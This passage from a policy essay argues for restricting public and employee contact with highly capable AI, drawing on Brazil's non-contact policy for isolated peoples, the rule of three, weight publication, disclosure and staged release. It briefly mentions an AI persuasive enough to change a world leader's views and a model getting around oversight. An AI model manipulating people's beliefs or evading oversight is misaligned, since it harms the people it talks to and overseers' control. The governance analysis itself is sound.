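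Other uses are harder to check than proofs. Tests catch many errors in computer code but can miss a hidden flaw. A laboratory can find out whether a designed protein binds to its target, though this takes longer than checking a proof. A doctor can order a scan to confirm a suggested diagnosis. No such check exists for advice on whether to forgive a brother, and the person asking may need several conversations to explain the quarrel. The rule would therefore let people use proofs first and personal advice last.

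A rule modelled on Brazil's would treat an AI that only talks to people as more dangerous than one that runs a laboratory, even though the first can look safer. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions an idea heard from senior figures in AI, to have a highly persuasive system talk politicians into banning dangerous AI. It asks who would volunteer to speak with the system after seeing one world leader come out with completely different views. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, would refuse, partly because they do not want their own values changed.

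An objection on the same page is that systems limited to proofs would give up most of AI's value. Computers beat people at chess in the 1990s without transforming the economy, but the much more general ChatGPT made people expect a transformation. Nor has anyone named a theorem whose proof would stop another developer from building something dangerous, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes proofs will save the world. A rule about exposure has a smaller aim, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth having even though it would protect nobody from AI.

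### Benefits lost and choices overridden

Restricting interaction would also harm people. If a medical system could prevent 20,000 deaths a year, delaying it by six months would result in about 10,000 deaths. These numbers are invented, but an agency would have to make similar estimates. It could easily get them wrong by treating the rule of three's upper limit as the expected harm from interaction, which would nearly always make delay look better than it is.

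The rule can let trained specialists use the system on other people's behalf, so that people lose fewer of its benefits. A doctor could check the AI's diagnosis and pass it on to patients, who would not have to talk with the AI themselves. Fewer patients would benefit than under open access, and the doctors would still be exposed to the AI. For tutoring or emotional support, people could keep using weaker systems in the meantime. They would lose only what the new system does better, though for some people that could be a great deal.

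A rule limiting contact with far more capable AI is harder to defend against the charge of paternalism than FUNAI's policy, because it would override the wishes of many adults, while FUNAI follows the wishes of isolated peoples. One reply is that nobody can yet tell these adults what they would be agreeing to. Another is that a person whose judgement deteriorates through such contact may also harm a spouse, a patient or an employee.

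Neither reply justifies a permanent ban. Adults take unknown risks in other parts of life, and someone who understands that the effects are unknown and still wants access has a fair complaint. Many countries restrict sales of new medicines until trials are complete but let volunteers join the trials. A rule for AI could do the same, with published conditions for ending the restriction.

### Rivals, secrecy and concentrated power

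A non-contact rule restrains only those who obey it. FUNAI can keep its own staff away from isolated peoples, but others want the resources near those peoples' land. A Repórter Brasil survey of 55 records of isolated peoples found that areas under review for rare earth and critical mineral mining surrounded 80% of them, according to Agência Brasil (2025). A careful AI developer likewise cannot stop a rival from releasing an equally capable system or publishing its weights for anyone to run.

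The test should be strictest for publishing a model's weights. The usual proposal for dealing with rivals is a common rule. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports slowing development through joint action by the leading companies and government measures that change their incentives. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and would delay superintelligence until 2040.

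Until such an agreement exists, one company's restraint would protect its own users and staff and perhaps gain some time. If anyone could already download an equally capable system, restricting one company's model would achieve little, and the plan for helping people after contact would matter more than the default of no contact.

A rule that kept the public away could also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else has. Their staff could use a system to plan business strategy or lobby governments, and outsiders might not know the system existed. Current safeguards against this are limited. The risk assessments in OpenAI's governance framework cover models released outside the company. They cover internal use only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight.

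The rule should therefore apply the necessity test to employees as strictly as to customers, and a benefit to the company should not be enough to pass it. The rule should also require disclosure. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. A developer could comply by reporting which unreleased systems it has, how many people use them and for what. Regulators and rivals would then at least know about the developer's advantage, although disclosure would not remove it.

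### Gradual release as controlled contact

Some developers argue that releasing AI in steps is safer than holding it back, because people find problems in use and society has time to adapt. The rule of three supports part of this argument. After a clean test on n people, the risk is probably below 3/n. If the developer then gives k times as many people access, the expected number of serious harms at the next stage is at most about:

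(3/n) × kn = 3k

With tenfold steps, the limit is about 30 people harmed at each stage. If the true risk were 0.1%, the first 3,000 people might all be fine, but around 30 of the next 30,000 would be harmed and the developer could stop. A developer that went straight from 3,000 people to a billion could harm a million. Six steps of at most tenfold would be enough to reach a billion users, and would take about three years if each lasted six months.

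Expanding access in steps works only if harm appears before the next step begins. If the harm took a year to develop, the system would reach 300,000 people just as the first cases appeared among the original 3,000.

The case for gradual release resembles Walker and Hill's case for controlled contact. Gradual release has one clear advantage over their plan, since a company can withdraw a system it runs itself. But it provides less care, because Walker and Hill wanted medical staff on site for at least a year, and AI companies do not routinely check on their users over any comparable period. By the standard of Walker and Hill's study, contact this badly organised should not go ahead.

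The argument about adaptation also depends on the pace of release. If a company replaces each model after a few months, nobody finds out how a year of using one affects people. The AI Futures Project also wants society to have time to adapt, but would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade rather than a year. A developer that relies on gradual release should therefore commit to the length of each stage before it knows how much money a shorter one would make.
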